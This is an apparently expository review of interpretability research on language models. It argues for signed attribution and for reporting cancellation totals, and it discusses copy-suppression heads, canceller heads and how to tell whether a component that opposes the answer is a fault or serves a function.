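The reason for ignoring signs in image explanations does not apply well to language models. A brighter pixel has no fixed meaning for the class. In a language model, once a researcher has chosen a readout, such as the right answer's logit minus the wrong one's, a negative effect means the same thing for every component. Reversing the readout flips all the signs together, so components that had opposite effects still do.

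Keeping the sign takes almost no extra computation in attribution patching, because the calculation produces a signed number before anyone takes its absolute value. Syed and colleagues selected edges by absolute score but plotted the distribution of the signed scores. Zhang and colleagues checked their unsigned ranking with a signed measure, by restricting the residual stream to the directions associated with selected parts. For two heads that they linked to comparing numbers, this restriction raised the logit difference by 0.32 and 0.40 on two number tasks and lowered it by 0.50 on the task with two names.

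A circuit diagram without signs can conceal whether an edge strengthens or weakens the model's preference for the right answer. In Syed and colleagues' documentation task, one edge had an unusually high attribution score, so their method would add it to the circuit early. But when they replaced its activation with the one from the other prompt, the model's preference for the right answer became slightly stronger.

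## The view that signs and opposing totals must be reported

An explanation that records the sign of every contribution can still mislead if it reports only their sum. Supporters of signed reporting therefore want to see the total support, the total opposition and the difference between them for every readout.

### Totals and the cancellation share

Let P be the sum of all positive contributions to a readout, and N the sum of the sizes of all negative ones. The net is P − N, and the sum of the absolute values is P + N. The share of this activity that cancels is

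cancellation share = 1 − |P − N| / (P + N).

This is Kramár and colleagues' cancellation ratio, applied to all the contributions to one prediction instead of to one component's effects on many prompts. The table shows the ratio for three predictions, starting with the earlier example with three heads.

| Contributions | P | N | P − N | P + N | Cancellation share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3.0, −2.8, +0.2 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 6.0 | 93% |
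| +0.3, +0.1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0% |
| +3.0, +2.8, +0.2 | 6.0 | 0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0% |

The first and second predictions have the same net, and the first and third have the same sum of absolute values. Reporting both P and N distinguishes all three. The difference between the first two matters if something in the model changes. Weakening all supporting contributions by 15% would reverse the first prediction, because 2.72 − 2.8 is −0.08, but would only lower the second from 0.4 to 0.34.

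Anyone who has the signed contributions can compute the opposing totals without running the model again. The totals do not show why some contributions oppose others, or what would happen without that opposition.

The totals P and N also depend on how finely one divides the model. If the heads contributing +3.0 and −2.8 belong to the same layer, counting by layer instead of by head gives a single contribution of +0.2 and hides the opposition between them. Splitting a component can raise P and N but never lower them, so totals are comparable only between reports that use the same units.

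Cancellation is severe when the units are very small. Oskin counted feed-forward units and attention channels in a small language model, and the opposing total was typically 20 times the net. The supporting total is then 21 times the net, which makes the cancellation share 98%. Across eighteen models, the median opposing total was seven times the net, for a share of 93%.

### DeepLIFT and the minimum function

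Many methods pass credit backwards through a network one layer at a time, so signed scores can lose track of cancellation before the final sum. If positive and negative inputs to a neuron cancel, a method that uses only their sum may divide the credit badly. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, addressed this with DeepLIFT, which explains how far an output differs from its value on a reference input, such as a blank image. Its optional RevealCancel rule handles the positive and negative parts separately.

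Their example is a small network that computes the smaller of two numbers:

min(i₁, i₂) = i₁ − max(0, i₁ − i₂).

When i₁ = 5 and i₂ = 3, with 0 as the reference for both, the middle neuron receives +5 and −3, so its input and output are both 2. The network's output is 5 − 2 = 3.

DeepLIFT's simpler rule, Rescale, multiplies each part of a neuron's input by the ratio of the change in output to the change in input. Here that ratio is 1, so the neuron's output consists of +5 from i₁ and −3 from i₂. The network subtracts this output from i₁, so i₁ contributes 5 − 5 = 0 and i₂ contributes 0 − (−3) = 3. Rescale therefore gives i₂ all the credit, although the result would have been 0 if i₁ had been 0.

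RevealCancel measures the effect of each part both with and without the other, and takes the average. With f(x) = max(0, x), the two effects are

positive part: ½[f(5) − f(0)] + ½[f(5 − 3) − f(−3)] = ½·5 + ½·2 = 3.5

negative part: ½[f(−3) − f(0)] + ½[f(5 − 3) − f(5)] = ½·0 + ½·(−3) = −1.5.

The contributions of 3.5 and −1.5 still add up to the neuron's output of 2. They are also the Shapley values of the positive and negative parts, treated as two participants. After the final subtraction, the inputs receive equal credit, with i₁ getting 5 − 3.5 = 1.5 and i₂ getting 0 − (−1.5) = 1.5.

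Both rules produce signed scores, but no final score in this example is negative. The benefit came from keeping support and opposition separate inside the network. DeepLIFT also handles the case where a neuron's positive and negative changes cancel exactly. Setting the neuron's multiplier to zero would then give a correct total but pass no credit to the neuron's inputs, so DeepLIFT gives the positive and negative changes each half of the connection's weight.

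Shrikumar and colleagues tested the rules on simulated DNA. A network had to detect whether a sequence contained two short patterns, GATA1 and TAL1. Rescale and two gradient-based methods sometimes gave TAL1 a score of zero or less when both patterns were present. Using RevealCancel in the network's fully connected layer corrected this.

Using RevealCancel in every layer made the scores noisier. For example, suppose a neuron outputs nothing unless its input reaches 4, and it receives +5 and −3. Its total input is 2, so it outputs nothing, and Rescale gives both parts a score of zero. RevealCancel gives them +2.5 and −2.5, because the positive part alone would have activated the neuron. If inputs below the threshold are noise, these scores reflect a conflict that doesn't affect the output.

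In a second experiment, Shrikumar and colleagues used importance scores to choose which pixels to erase so that a handwritten 8 would look like a 3 or a 6 to a classifier. This requires knowing which pixels count for one digit and against another. DeepLIFT with RevealCancel did best. Guided Backprop did poorly, and the researchers suggest this may be because it discards negative gradients during backpropagation.

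### Writers and cancellers

Wang's June 2026 study provides the clearest evidence that language models contain large opposing groups. It examined three Pythia models, with 410 million, 1 billion and 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contained four pairs of numbers from 0 to 7, each labelled A or B according to a hidden rule, followed by a fifth pair for the model to label. For example, if the rule assigns A to pairs that add up to more than 7, the model should label 6 and 3 as A.

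There were two families of rules. In the "hierarchical" family, the label depends on whether the first number exceeds 3, the second exceeds 3, the sum exceeds 7, or the two numbers are equal. In the "modular" family, it depends on whether the sum is divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7. Two families and three models give six settings. Wang was interested in function-vector heads, attention heads whose outputs carry information about the task that the examples demonstrate, and studied them in three stages:

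1. **Screening.** On 192 prompts, Wang computed each head's direct logit attribution to the right label minus the wrong one, and subtracted the average attribution after shuffling the labels of the examples. Heads with a statistically significant remainder went on a shortlist, along with the 20 to 27 heads that had the largest absolute attributions before the subtraction. The shortlists contained 20 to 30 heads.
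2. **Assigning signs.** Wang then used 200 pairs of prompts that ended in the same question but demonstrated different rules. An intervention on a head's direct path to the output showed how far that head moved the readout from its value under the second rule toward its value under the first. Heads that accounted for at least +5% of the difference became "writers", and heads at −5% or below became "cancellers".
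3. **Testing.** With the groups fixed, Wang set the outputs of the writers, the cancellers or both to zero on 500 new prompts.

The six settings produced 54 writers and 27 cancellers, counting a head twice if it had a role in both families. The table gives the average change in the readout, in nats, and the share of correct answers before and after removing the cancellers.

| Setting | Writers removed | Cancellers removed | Both removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy without cancellers |
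|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical, 410M | −0.25 | +0.29 | 0.00 | 54.6% | 61.4% |
| Hierarchical, 1B | −0.56 | +0.16 | −0.43 | 57.6% | 60.0% |
| Hierarchical, 1.4B | −0.32 | +0.15 | −0.13 | 60.8% | 65.4% |
| Modular, 410M | −0.39 | +0.16 | −0.14 | 55.6% | 59.0% |
| Modular, 1B | −0.99 | +0.21 | −0.78 | 54.6% | 58.2% |
| Modular, 1.4B | −0.49 | +0.13 | −0.38 | 56.2% | 59.8% |

The signs held on new prompts in every setting, and removing the cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. Assuming the two groups are the only contributors, the cancellation share ranges from about a third in the 1B model on modular rules to 93% in the 410M model on hierarchical rules.

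The exact zero in the first row is partly due to chance and the method. On five other random selections of 500 prompts, removing both groups lowered the readout by 0.05 to 0.07. When Wang replaced the heads' outputs with their averages instead of zeros, the readout fell by 0.17. The two groups' separate effects remained large and opposite in all these tests, so the finding of strong hidden opposition does not depend on the combined effect being exactly zero.

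Wang also ranked the heads in each setting by the absolute effect of replacing their outputs with averages, and took the top 20. In the hierarchical settings, these lists included 9 of the 14 cancellers but only 1 of the 27 writers. In the modular settings, they included 16 of the 27 writers but only 1 of the 13 cancellers. Someone with only the unsigned lists could not have known that the hierarchical lists contained more heads that opposed the right answer than supported it, and that the reverse was true of the modular lists. But the ranking measured a head's effect through all later parts of the model, whereas the roles were based on its direct path to the output, which may explain why most of the heads on the lists had neither role.

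The accuracy gains deserve caution because the models hardly performed the task. If all pairs of numbers and all rules were equally common, and the same letter always meant that the condition held, a program that always answered with the other letter would be right 61% of the time on the hierarchical rules and 71% on the modular ones. The models scored between 55% and 61%. Removing heads could therefore improve accuracy just by pushing a model toward the more common letter.

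Accuracy and the average readout can also move in opposite directions. Removing both groups from the 410M model on the modular rules lowered the average readout by 0.14 but raised accuracy from 55.6% to 64.0%. This can happen when small changes near the boundary correct many answers while a few large changes elsewhere lower the average.

Some evidence suggests that the cancellers respond to the examples rather than simply favouring one letter. In each setting, Wang took the canceller with the most negative direct contribution and shuffled the information it read from different positions, keeping its attention weights fixed. This removed 52% to 83% of its negative contribution. But the study covers small models and artificial tasks, and does not show how common such groups are in larger models doing ordinary work.

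### Opposition that every token receives

A large opposing total suggests that the model found strong evidence against an answer. Oskin tested this interpretation on pairs of positions in ordinary text. The last four tokens were the same at both positions, but earlier context led the model to predict token X at the first and token Y at the second. If the model used special opposing components to reject X at the second position, X should face more opposition there than a token that was never a serious candidate.

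X lost because the components supporting Y were stronger, not because other components specifically opposed X. In the small language model, the opposing total for X was 0.96 times the supporting total, compared with 0.97 for another plausible token and 1.02 for a random one. Removing the eight components that opposed X most strongly raised its logit by 0.3. In GPT-2, the same operation raised X's logit by 1.6 and the other plausible token's by 1.8.

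Much of the opposing total is also constant across positions. In the small model, components' average activity over all positions accounted for about three quarters of both the supporting and the opposing totals. Oskin therefore treats most of the opposing total as a by-product of how the model moves and organizes information, and prefers to count the components that make up the net total.

This is compatible with Wang's results. Oskin counted tens of thousands of small parts, whereas Wang counted whole heads, and Oskin left out Pythia because its layers run attention and the feed-forward block in parallel. They also used different readouts. If a component lowers the logits of answers X and Y by 1 each, it adds 1 to the opposing total for X but nothing to the difference between the two logits. This difference therefore leaves out the opposition that both answers receive, so its P and N are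 easier to interpret than those of a single logit.

Oskin's results support keeping signs when choosing components. Removing the 64 components with the largest positive contributions lowered the predicted token's logit by 5.5 times the average change in other tokens' logits. The ratio was 3.2 when the 64 components were chosen by absolute contribution, because some of them opposed the prediction.

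### Adding up signed paths

As with exercise and weight gain, a component's effects along different paths can cancel. Suppose that component S raises component M by 2. Each unit of M raises the readout by 1.5 directly and lowers it by 1.4 through a later component. The two paths from S contribute

2 × 1.5 = +3.0 and 2 × (−1.4) = −2.8,

so the net effect is +0.2.

Oskin argues for adding such paths with their signs, and contrasts this with a method that Abnar and Zuidema developed for attention weights. Their method treats the model as a network of pipes, with each weight as a pipe's capacity, and computes the largest possible flow from an input to the output. Capacities cannot be negative, so applying the method to signed contributions would require taking absolute values or dropping the negative ones.

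The largest flow also differs from a path sum because it measures how much could pass through the network, not how much arrives. The connection with the lowest capacity limits each path. In the example, both paths start with the connection from S to M. If that connection has a capacity of 2, the flow from S cannot exceed 2, whatever the signs of the later connections. Abnar and Zuidema wanted to avoid counting such shared connections twice. Sharing a connection causes no error in a signed sum, because 2 × 1.5 − 2 × 1.4 equals 2 × (1.5 − 1.4).

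The argument applies to contributions that behave linearly around one run. It does not predict the result of an ablation, because removing some components may change what the rest compute. As a next step, Oskin proposes ranking components by their total signed influence along paths, so no one has yet tested whether this identifies them better than direct contributions do.

### Neurons with two directions

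In many current language models, even a single neuron needs a sign to make its output intelligible. These models use gated feed-forward blocks, in which each neuron takes two readings of the residual stream, *g* and *v*, and adds

Swish(g) · v · w

to the stream. The vector *w* is the neuron's fixed output direction. Swish is a function that stays near zero when *g* is very negative and is close to *g* when *g* is large and positive, so *g* acts as a gate. If *g* is 3, Swish(g) is about 2.9. The neuron then adds 5.7·w when *v* is 2, and −5.7·w when *v* is −2. The size is the same, but the second output lowers every logit that the first one raises.

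Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, give an example from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. One neuron adds the name "John" in prompts about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Its gate opens only for negative activations, so it adds the reverse of its output vector *w*. Someone who knew only the size of the activation and looked up what *w* promotes would get the neuron's effect backwards.

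*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata from the interpretability company Goodfire, treats the two signs of a neuron's activation as separate "poles". In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related ones, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata warns that the figures depend on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one job.

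Related work suggests the separation is useful. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. Oskin reports that in models with gated blocks, nearly half of the components that carry a prediction have negative activations.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports tests of 23 models in which larger models needed more neurons per token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. This affects how long an explanation has to be, but it is no reason to merge a neuron's two poles.

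A neuron's activation and its contribution to an answer can have different signs. If a neuron's activation is −4 and its output vector lowers the logit of "John" by 0.5 per unit of activation, the neuron contributes (−4) × (−0.5) = +2 to that logit. A report needs the activation's sign to describe what the neuron writes and the contribution's sign to say whether this helps the answer.

### Whether a sign belongs to the component

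Critics can object that a component has no sign of its own. The labels "supports" and "opposes" describe its relation to a task, a baseline and a readout, and changing any of these can reverse which label applies.

Wang tested the cancellers from the 410M model's hierarchical rules on other tasks. These heads opposed the right answer on the hierarchical rules, but removing them on prompts asking for antonyms lowered the correct word's logit by 1.56, so they seem to support correct antonyms. On prompts asking for the capitals of countries, removing them raised the right answer's logit, so they opposed it there too.

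A contribution is measured as a difference from a baseline, so its sign can depend on which baseline is used. If a head adds 2 to the readout on one prompt and 3 on average, its contribution on that prompt is +2 compared with zero and −1 compared with its average. Wang's groups kept their opposite effects on the readout whether their outputs were replaced with zeros or with averages, but their effects on accuracy were less stable. In the 1B model on modular rules, replacing the writers' outputs with zeros lowered accuracy from 54.6% to 31.2%, while replacing them with averages raised it to 63.4%. Shrikumar and colleagues advise choosing the baseline according to the difference one wants to measure, and sometimes using several.

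The readout raises a more basic problem. A model turns its logits z into probabilities by the formula

p(t) = exp(z_t) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

Adding a constant *c* to every logit multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by exp(c), so no probability changes. A component that adds 2 to every logit appears to support every token but has no effect on the prediction. The sign therefore needs a contrast between answers. Suppose that a component adds 1 to the logit of "Paris", 3 to that of "Rome" and nothing to that of "Madrid":

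| Readout | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Logit of "Paris" | +1 |
| "Paris" minus "Rome" | −2 |
| "Paris" minus "Madrid" | +1 |
| "Paris" minus the average of all three | −0.33 |

DeepLIFT can subtract the average contribution to all classes from the contribution to each class. Oskin measures the effect of an ablation by the margin, the predicted token's logit minus that of its strongest competitor. Removing components shrinks the residual stream, and the model's final rescaling step then inflates all logits together. In some of the models tested, the raw logit and the margin changed in opposite directions in up to 45% of cases.

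This also weakens the antonym result. For the two rule families, Wang measured the difference between the labels' log-probabilities, which equals the difference between their logits and is unaffected by a common shift. For antonyms and capitals, Wang measured only the correct word's logit, so part of the drop of 1.56 may be a shift in every word's logit. Because the task and the readout changed together, the experiment cannot separate their effects.

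Supporters of signed reporting can accept all of this, because size depends on the question as much as sign does. In the table above, the absolute contribution of the same component is 1, 2 or 0.33. An unsigned score therefore still depends on the task, the baseline and the readout. Once a report gives all three, the sign is as well defined as the size, and a reader can check it.

Signs can also carry over to related tasks. When Wang applied the groups from one rule family to the other, writers still supported the right label and cancellers still opposed it in all six comparisons. The reversal appeared only on a quite different task. "Canceller" is therefore a reasonable name for a head's role in those rule tasks but not for the head itself, especially since opposing an answer may serve another purpose. In copy suppression, for example, heads suppress words that earlier parts of the model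 copy too strongly from the prompt.

A component's effect must also be distinguishable from zero before a report gives it a sign. Removing head 4 in layer 11 of the 410M model lowered the correct antonym's logit by 0.069, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.028 to 0.109. On capitals, removing it lowered the logit by 0.005, but the interval ran from a fall of 0.033 to a rise of 0.025. Among the cancellers of both rule families, this head had the most negative direct contribution. A report could say that the head opposes the correct label on the rule tasks and weakly supports the correct word on antonyms, but should give it no sign on capitals.

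## Whether components that oppose the answer are faults

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes two attention heads in the language model GPT-2 small that lower the score of the right answer. The paper studies indirect object identification, in which the model should continue a prompt such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with "Mary". The model still gets the answer right more than 99% of the time. Over more than 100,000 prompts, the logit of the right name exceeded that of the repeated name by 3.56 on average, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the repeated one. The two heads look like faults because the difference would be larger without them.

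### Name movers, negative heads and S-inhibition heads

Wang and colleagues located the heads by path patching, a form of activation patching that changes only chosen routes through the model. They replaced one head's output at a time with its value on a sentence with three unrelated names, and let the change reach the logits without passing through other heads. The logit difference fell sharply for heads 9.6 (head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero), 9.9 and 10.0, and rose for heads 10.7 and 11.10.

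The first three are the name movers, which attend mainly to the right name. The researchers tested whether these heads copy whatever name they attend to by calculating which logits each head would raise if it attended only to a given name. That name's logit was among the five highest more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 are negative name movers, which lower the logits of the names they attend to. They passed the same test 98% of the time when the sign of their output was reversed.

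The S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10), which steer the name movers away from "John", read from the second mention of that name. Their output contains information about which name is repeated and where it first occurred. When the researchers reversed only the position information, the average logit difference went from 3.55 to −0.99. Reversing both brought it to −3.16, so the logit for "John" was then higher by almost as much as the logit for "Mary" had been originally.

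The table shows the effect of replacing each group's outputs with averages. The researchers measured this within their proposed circuit, which has a logit difference of 3.10 when all its heads are working.

| Heads removed | Effect of these heads in the intact circuit | Logit difference without them |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | Raise the name they attend to, usually the right one | 2.11 |
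| Two negative name movers | Lower the name they attend to, usually the right one | 4.07 |
| Four S-inhibition heads | Turn the name movers' attention away from the repeated name | 0.24 |

Removing the S-inhibition heads nearly destroys the preference for the right name, while removing the negative name movers strengthens it. The two kinds of head are easy to confuse because both suppress something. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), for example, reproduces a GPT-5 answer that describes the S-inhibition heads as suppressing the repeated name's logit, although they act mainly through the name movers' attention.

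### Copy suppression

Wang and colleagues speculated that the negative heads might help the model hedge, so that its mistakes are less costly. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, investigated what head 10.7 does in ordinary web text and found a process with three steps:

1. Earlier layers predict a word that already appears in the text. After "All's fair in love and", they predict "love".
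2. The head attends back to the earlier "love".
3. The head lowers the logit of "love", which makes other words, including "war", more probable.

The same steps explain the head's behaviour in the indirect object task. The name movers predict "Mary", which appears earlier in the sentence, so the head lowers the logit for "Mary". Here the copied word is correct, so the head opposes the answer, but not strongly enough to change the model's choice.

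Part of the evidence comes from analyzing the head's weights without running the model on any text. McDougall and colleagues calculated how the head would change every logit if it attended to a single token. For 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, the attended token was among the ten whose logits fell most. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the". The researchers also calculated where the head would attend if the model were predicting a given token. For 95.7% of tokens, an earlier occurrence of that token attracted the most attention. The match was much weaker when the researchers replaced the prediction with the token's representation as an input. This counts against the explanation that the head simply matches similar vectors because GPT-2 uses the same vectors for reading and predicting tokens.

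They also removed everything the head does except copy suppression. From each earlier token, they kept only the part of the head's output that lowers that token's own logit. They kept this only for the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and replaced the rest with averages. The share of the head's effect that copy suppression explains is then

1 − D(copy suppression only) / D(head removed),

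where *D* is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the intact model's predictions. The result was 76.9%. If removing the head shifted the predictions by 0.100 on this measure, keeping only copy suppression would leave a shift of 0.023.

This percentage has no natural zero point, because each restriction on its own also preserved more than half of the effect of many other heads. It is also unsigned, because it is based on a divergence. In the published version of *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2024) repeated the calculation with the model's prediction error. Copy suppression accounted for 82% of the head's net effect on the error, but only 45% when they added up the absolute changes on individual tokens. Copy suppression therefore explains most of the head's average benefit, but less of its effect on individual tokens.

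A narrower test can suggest a different role for the same head. Some researchers gave models prompts containing a false statement and credited certain heads with helping the model recall the truth. According to *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025), head 10.7 seems to suppress copying in general. The same operation would therefore support the right answer when the statement in the prompt is false and oppose it when the statement is true.

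### How lowering the right answer can reduce error

Training adjusts a language model to reduce its loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Confident mistakes increase the loss a lot, while extra confidence in a right answer reduces it very little.

Suppose a model is choosing between a word it has already seen and one alternative, and the repeated word is right in 95% of such cases. The model's copying heads put the repeated word 4 logits ahead, which gives it a probability of 98%. A suppressing head reduces the lead to 3 logits, which lowers the probability to the correct 95%.

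| | Lead of 4 | Lead of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss when the repeated word is right | 0.018 | 0.049 |
| Loss when the alternative is right | 4.018 | 3.049 |
| Average loss | 0.218 | 0.199 |

The head makes the prediction worse in 95% of cases but lowers the average loss. It never changes the model's top-ranked word, so accuracy stays the same. The head would appear only harmful in a test where the repeated word is always right, such as the indirect object task.

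The measurements on web text fit this explanation. McDougall and colleagues found that removing head 10.7's direct effect on the logits raised the average loss by 0.0102, from about 3.03. That increase lowers the typical probability of the right token by about 1%, a noticeable amount for one of the model's 144 heads. Removing only the effects that pass through later parts of the model raised the loss by 0.0016. Without the head's direct effect, the model also went from overconfident on average to underconfident.

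The head helped on only slightly more tokens than it harmed. Heads that don't suppress also do frequent harm, since most heads in the last three layers directly harmed the prediction on more than a quarter of tokens. Two heads, 8.10 and 9.5, harmed it on most tokens but still helped on average. Counting how often a head opposes the right token therefore doesn't show whether the model would do better without that head.

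This evidence doesn't establish why such heads develop. McDougall and colleagues considered whether the heads prevent overconfidence, correct crude copying by earlier layers, or cancel a tendency to repeat the current token that arises when a model uses the same vectors for input and output. The last explanation can't be complete, because models with separate vectors also have suppressing heads. The improvement in calibration may be a side effect.

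*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) supports the idea that copying creates errors for suppression to correct. The study tracked Pythia models' performance on the indirect object task during training. After 2,000 steps, the 160-million-parameter model preferred the right name on only 32% of prompts, although its loss on ordinary text was falling steadily. One cause was a group of heads that copied the repeated name. Replacing their outputs with averages raised the logit difference by 0.80 from a starting value of −0.75.

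The head that later lowers the repeated name's score was almost inactive at this stage, giving that name less than 1% of its attention. For each of three models, the researchers transplanted the mature head into the early version of the model. This alone produced 35% to 68% of the improvement that the rest of training would bring. Unlike GPT-2 small's negative heads, this head lowers the wrong name's score and so supports the answer. The experiment shows that suppression can correct copying, but it does not explain why some heads lower the correct name's score.

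### The same roles in a larger model

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, looked for the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 medium, the next larger model in the family. They found the same kinds of heads, but the negative head, 19.1, attends only to the second mention of the repeated name. It lowers the logit of "John" rather than "Mary", and it had the largest direct effect of any head in favour of the right answer. A negative head lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, so whether it helps or opposes the right answer depends on where it attends.

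Merullo and colleagues then studied a second task, in which the prompt lists three objects with their colours and asks for the colour of one. GPT-2 medium always answered with one of the three colours but chose the right one only 49.6% of the time. Of the most important heads for this task, 78% were also important for the task with names. The inhibition heads were active but spread their attention over all the colours, so they didn't help the name movers choose the right one. The negative head mostly attended to the first token of the prompt and had very little effect.

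Replacing the inhibition heads' outputs improved the logit difference by 1% to 3%, so the heads looked like minor faults when judged by removal. The researchers then tried making three inhibition heads and the negative head divide their attention equally between the two wrong colours, and let this change affect the rest of the model.

| Heads redirected to the wrong colours | Accuracy |
|---|---|
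| None | 49.6% |
| Negative head | 78.1% |
| Three inhibition heads | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

Redirecting the inhibition heads introduced no new mistakes and reduced the name movers' attention to the wrong colours, as expected from the circuit for the first task. This is not a practical way to repair the model, because the researchers had to know the right answer to choose where the heads should attend. But it shows that the heads could help the model answer correctly and lacked the right input. Removing them would have raised the logit difference by a few per cent, but it would also have destroyed a mechanism that could nearly double the accuracy.

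McDougall and colleagues found copy suppression in several other families of models, including Pythia models with 6 billion parameters. It was weaker in Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, where the heads did not divide into supporting and opposing groups on the task with names. The strong opposition in GPT-2 small may therefore be unusual, and larger models may use more heads for the same function.

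### Suppression as the computation

In some tasks, ruling out wrong answers is a large part of finding the right one. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained a small transformer to solve Sudoku puzzles, in which each digit must appear exactly once in every row, column and 3 × 3 box. The model solved 97.5% of new puzzles. Many heads in its middle layers attend to particular rows, columns or boxes, lowering the logits of digits already there and raising those of digits still missing.

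To test this, Kniazev and Fijalkow replaced the outputs of three heads with averages and measured the logits of illegal moves (moves that would repeat a digit). For each head, they compared the region it covers with a similar region it doesn't cover.

| Region the head covers | Change in illegal logits in that region | Change in the comparison region |
|---|---|---|
| Columns 4–6 | +1.43 | −0.17 |
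| Rows 7–9 | +1.69 | −0.22 |
| Central box | +0.94 | −0.11 |

Removing each head made illegal moves more plausible in its own region and slightly less plausible elsewhere. A logit increase of 1.69 makes an illegal move more than five times as probable relative to a move whose logit stays the same. These heads oppose wrong answers, so they would not count as faults, but someone who recorded only their large negative contributions could mistake them for heads like 10.7.

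A large positive contribution can reveal little about how the model chooses an answer. In the model's final layer, 91 neurons each respond when only one digit remains possible in a particular cell. Such a neuron raises the logits of all nine digits in that cell by nearly the same amount. This determines which cell the model fills next, but the earlier layers have already ranked the right digit first in 98.8% of these cases, partly by lowering the logits of the other digits. The evidence comes from one small model and one kind of puzzle, in which the rules state exactly what to exclude.

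*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". A model could complete this prompt by lowering the logits of amphibians, or by building a representation of "not an amphibian" that raises the logits of mammals and birds. The researchers examined which tokens the middle attention layers of two models raised and lowered most, and had another language model judge whether these tokens were related to the negated phrase.

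In more than 80% of examples, at least one layer strongly raised words that fitted the negation, such as "solid" for "not gas". In more than 30%, a layer strongly lowered words related to the excluded idea. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models use both processes but rely more on building the negative concept. The percentages count how often related words appeared near the top or bottom of a list, not how far each process moved the answer, so they only roughly indicate the balance between the two.

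The two processes can also happen in different heads. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) describes a head in the language model Gemma 3 that lowers the original answer when the question is negated. Undoing the part of its effect that comes from the answer words in the prompt made the original answer about 14% more probable. In one example, the head lowered "Red" and raised words related to black, but the model answered "Blue". Ranking heads by their support for "Blue" could miss this head, although it helps "Blue" become the answer by lowering "Red".

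### When removing a head improves a task

Some heads do lower a model's score on a task, as the accuracy gains from removing cancellers in Pythia models suggested. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026) searched for such heads in *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*. They removed each head in turn on one set of examples, took the ten whose removal helped most, and tried removing every combination of up to three of them. They then tested the best combination on new examples, so a lucky choice on the first set could not explain the result.

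Accuracy rose for all three models on all four tasks, which covered arithmetic, programming and language. The largest gain was in arithmetic, where the 3-billion-parameter model SmolLM3 went from 70.4% to 83.5%. Most of the other gains were between 1 and 3 percentage points.

Nguyen and colleagues also showed how a head like this can arise in a model that has been trained as well as possible. In their simplified example, a model performs two tasks equally often, and both include an input *U* that is +1 or −1. The right output for the first task ignores *U*, while for the second it includes 2*U*. The model has to use the same weight *k* for *U* in both tasks, so the squared errors are

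first task: k², second task: (2 − k)².

The average error is smallest at *k* = 1, where the error on each task is 1. The researchers proved that ordinary training from small random weights can concentrate the use of *U* in a single head. Removing that head sets *k* to zero. The error on the first task then falls from 1 to 0, but the error on the second rises from 1 to 4, so the average rises from 1 to 2. The head therefore harms the first task but lowers the average error. Nguyen and colleagues do not claim that this explains the gains in the real language models.

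Attribution scores may not show which removals would help. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) ranks attention heads by their SHAP values in code-completion experiments. In a 15-billion-parameter model, removing a few heads from either the positive or the negative end of the ranking could increase the number of correct predictions, by up to 271. Removing too many from either end made every correct prediction wrong. In a smaller model, removing negative heads caused this collapse sooner than removing positive ones.

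The late attention layers in Zhou and colleagues' study are stronger candidates for faults. Llama-3.1 chose the right answer on 95.2% of the ordinary prompts but only 50.5% of the negated ones. On negated prompts, attention in the later layers promoted words commonly associated with the topic, so the model might complete "An animal that cannot fly is a" with "bird". When the researchers disabled this attention by letting the heads attend only to the first token and the current one, accuracy on negated prompts rose to 67.8% and performance on ordinary prompts hardly fell. All six models tested improved, by 8 to 21 percentage points. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers reported the best result across all possible starting layers for the intervention.

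### Telling a fault from a function

If removing a head improves performance on one task, the head may be useless, a compromise between tasks, or a safeguard against rare but serious errors. To distinguish these cases, one has to remove the head and measure the loss on a broad sample of the inputs the model is meant to handle. Head 10.7 has a function by this standard, because removing it raises the loss on web text. A head would be a fault if removing it lowered the loss or left it unchanged, and made no important task worse. The gain in accuracy alone cannot show whether the arithmetic heads in SmolLM3 are faults.

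The loss is a better measure here than accuracy or the logit difference. In the example with the repeated word, removing the suppressing head makes the predictions worse, but only the loss shows this. Accuracy stays the same, and the average logit difference in favour of the right word increases because that word is usually the repeated one.

Removal can also mislead when a head is useful but too strong. Suppose the suppressing head in that example reduced the lead by 2 instead of 1. The average loss would be 0.227 with the head and 0.218 without it, so removing it would look like an improvement. But halving its output would lower the loss further, to 0.199. Measuring the loss with the head at several strengths between zero and normal would reveal this. Redirecting a head's attention, as Merullo and colleagues did, can show whether the problem lies in what the head does or in the information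 it receives.

Whether a component is a fault still depends on what the model is for. Language models are trained to predict ordinary text, in which "bird" often follows a mention of flying. A head that promotes this association may lower the loss on such text but be a fault in a question-answering system. To judge the head in that system, the broad sample should consist of questions people actually ask, including negated ones in realistic proportions.

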